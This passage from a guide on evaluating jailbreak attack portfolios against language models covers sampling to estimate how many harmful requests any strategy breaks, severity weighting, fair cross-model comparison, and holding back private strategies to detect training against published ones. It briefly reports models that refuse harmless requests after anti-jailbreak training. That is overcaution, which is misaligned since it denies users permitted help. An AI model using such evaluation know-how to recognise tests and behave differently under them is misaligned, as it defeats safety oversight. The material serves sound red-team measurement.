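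To estimate a union rate with fewer runs, a tester should run every strategy on a random sample of the requests. The share of sampled requests on which at least one strategy succeeds is an unbiased estimate of the union rate. About 385 requests are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, however large the full set is, and about 250 are enough if the rate is near 20% or 80%.

Leaving out individual entries doesn't work as well. If a tester in the running example tried two randomly chosen strategies on each request, they would break an average of 6.5 of the ten requests, not nine. Such a sample can still give fair estimates of each strategy's success rate.

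The tester can also save tries by no longer testing a request after its first confirmed success. In the order A, C, D, B, the running example then takes 18 tries instead of 40 and still gives the exact union rate and every value of $S_k$. But stopping early leaves gaps in the table, as AutoAttack does, so the tester can't calculate the Shapley shares, the remaining union or the estimated gain.

The tester can fill that gap by completing the rows for a random sample of all the requests. With 400 requests and 20 strategies, the full table takes 8,000 tries. If stopping early averages six tries per request, it takes 2,400. Completing 100 rows adds about 1,400, for a total of 3,800. The tester must confirm each success before stopping, since a false one would end the row too soon.

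With hundreds of variants, even a few complete rows may be too many to run. The tester can then use the greedy rule on the development requests to choose a portfolio, and check a random sample of the discarded variants. Suppose the rule discards 1,400 variants, and 50 of them, drawn at random, break none of the requests the portfolio missed. The tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the discarded variants would break any of those requests, but that could still be more than 80 variants.

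### Severity

A request for help with a nerve agent shouldn't count the same as one for a fake review. With a weight $w_i$ for each request, the union rate becomes

$$U_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i\max_s y_{is}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If each weapons request in the running example counts four times as much as a fraud request, the union rate falls from 90% to 84%. The best single strategy changes from A, which now scores 20%, to C, which scores 48%. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because the ten requests now carry about as much information as seven equally weighted ones.

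Whoever chooses the weights can change the result, so the tester should fix them before the test and publish a separate card for each level of severity. In the running example, the best single rate and the union rate are both 100% for fraud, but 60% and 80% for weapons. A single weighted average would hide that having a choice of strategies matters only for weapons.

Severity weights can't make up for a lack of evidence about rare harms. Kaur considers a test to distinguish a harmful rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 requests without a success can't halve the odds that the model has the higher rate rather than the lower one. A developer who needs assurance about such a harm has to rely on other evidence, such as a long search by experts at breaking unsafe models.

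### Comparing models tested with different portfolios

When two testers used different lists of strategies, the simplest fair comparison uses only the strategies both ran, with the same requests, number of tries and judge. If they have no strategies in common, they should agree on a small set and run it on both models.

Suppose the lists differ only in length, with ten strategies tested on one model and 30 on the other. Testers can then compare the union of the ten with the average union of ten drawn at random from the 30. The averaging formula used earlier for missing strategies gives this average directly from the outcome table. Each draw should contain the same number of strategies from each family as the shorter list. The comparison is still approximate, because two strategies from the same family, such as role-play, can differ greatly in strength.

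Direct comparisons can be misleading. In the MLCommons benchmark, attacks lowered the share of safe answers much less in version 1.0 than in version 0.5, but the MLCommons team warns against reading this as progress because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

A comparison is also unfair if a tester developed the attacks on one of the models. The MLCommons team excludes such models, but discovered after the test that one attack had used a version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was among the tested models, to write its prompts. The team kept the result and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

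A shared set should contain strategies whose success varies between models. Kaur points out that a method that succeeds 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike gives no evidence about which kind the tester has.

### Training against a published portfolio

Publishing a portfolio of attacks lets other researchers repeat the test, but it also lets developers train their models against those attacks. Dai and colleagues, who study image classifiers, distinguish developers who know all, some or none of the attacks their models will face. They consider partial knowledge the most realistic case, since attackers use known methods as well as new ones.

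A tester can reproduce that case by publishing half of the portfolio and keeping the rest private. Some of the private strategies should be new versions of published ones, to test whether a defence still works when the wording changes. Others should come from families missing from the public half.

The private strategies may be stronger than the published ones, so the tester also needs results from a model that predates the publication. Suppose the older model's union rate is 70% on the public half and 72% on the private half, while a new model's rates are 20% and 60%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 40, which suggests that the new model's defences work mainly against the published strategies. The private rate is then the better guide to what an attacker with new strategies could do. The tester should replace the private half periodically, because a developer who hosts the model can see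 the prompts in its logs.

A developer can also lower both rates by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The MLCommons team notes that such a model may refuse even a harmless request, and lists this as one possible reason why three of the eight models it tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak attempts than to plain requests. The tester can check for this by applying the same strategies to harmless requests and reporting how many the model refuses.
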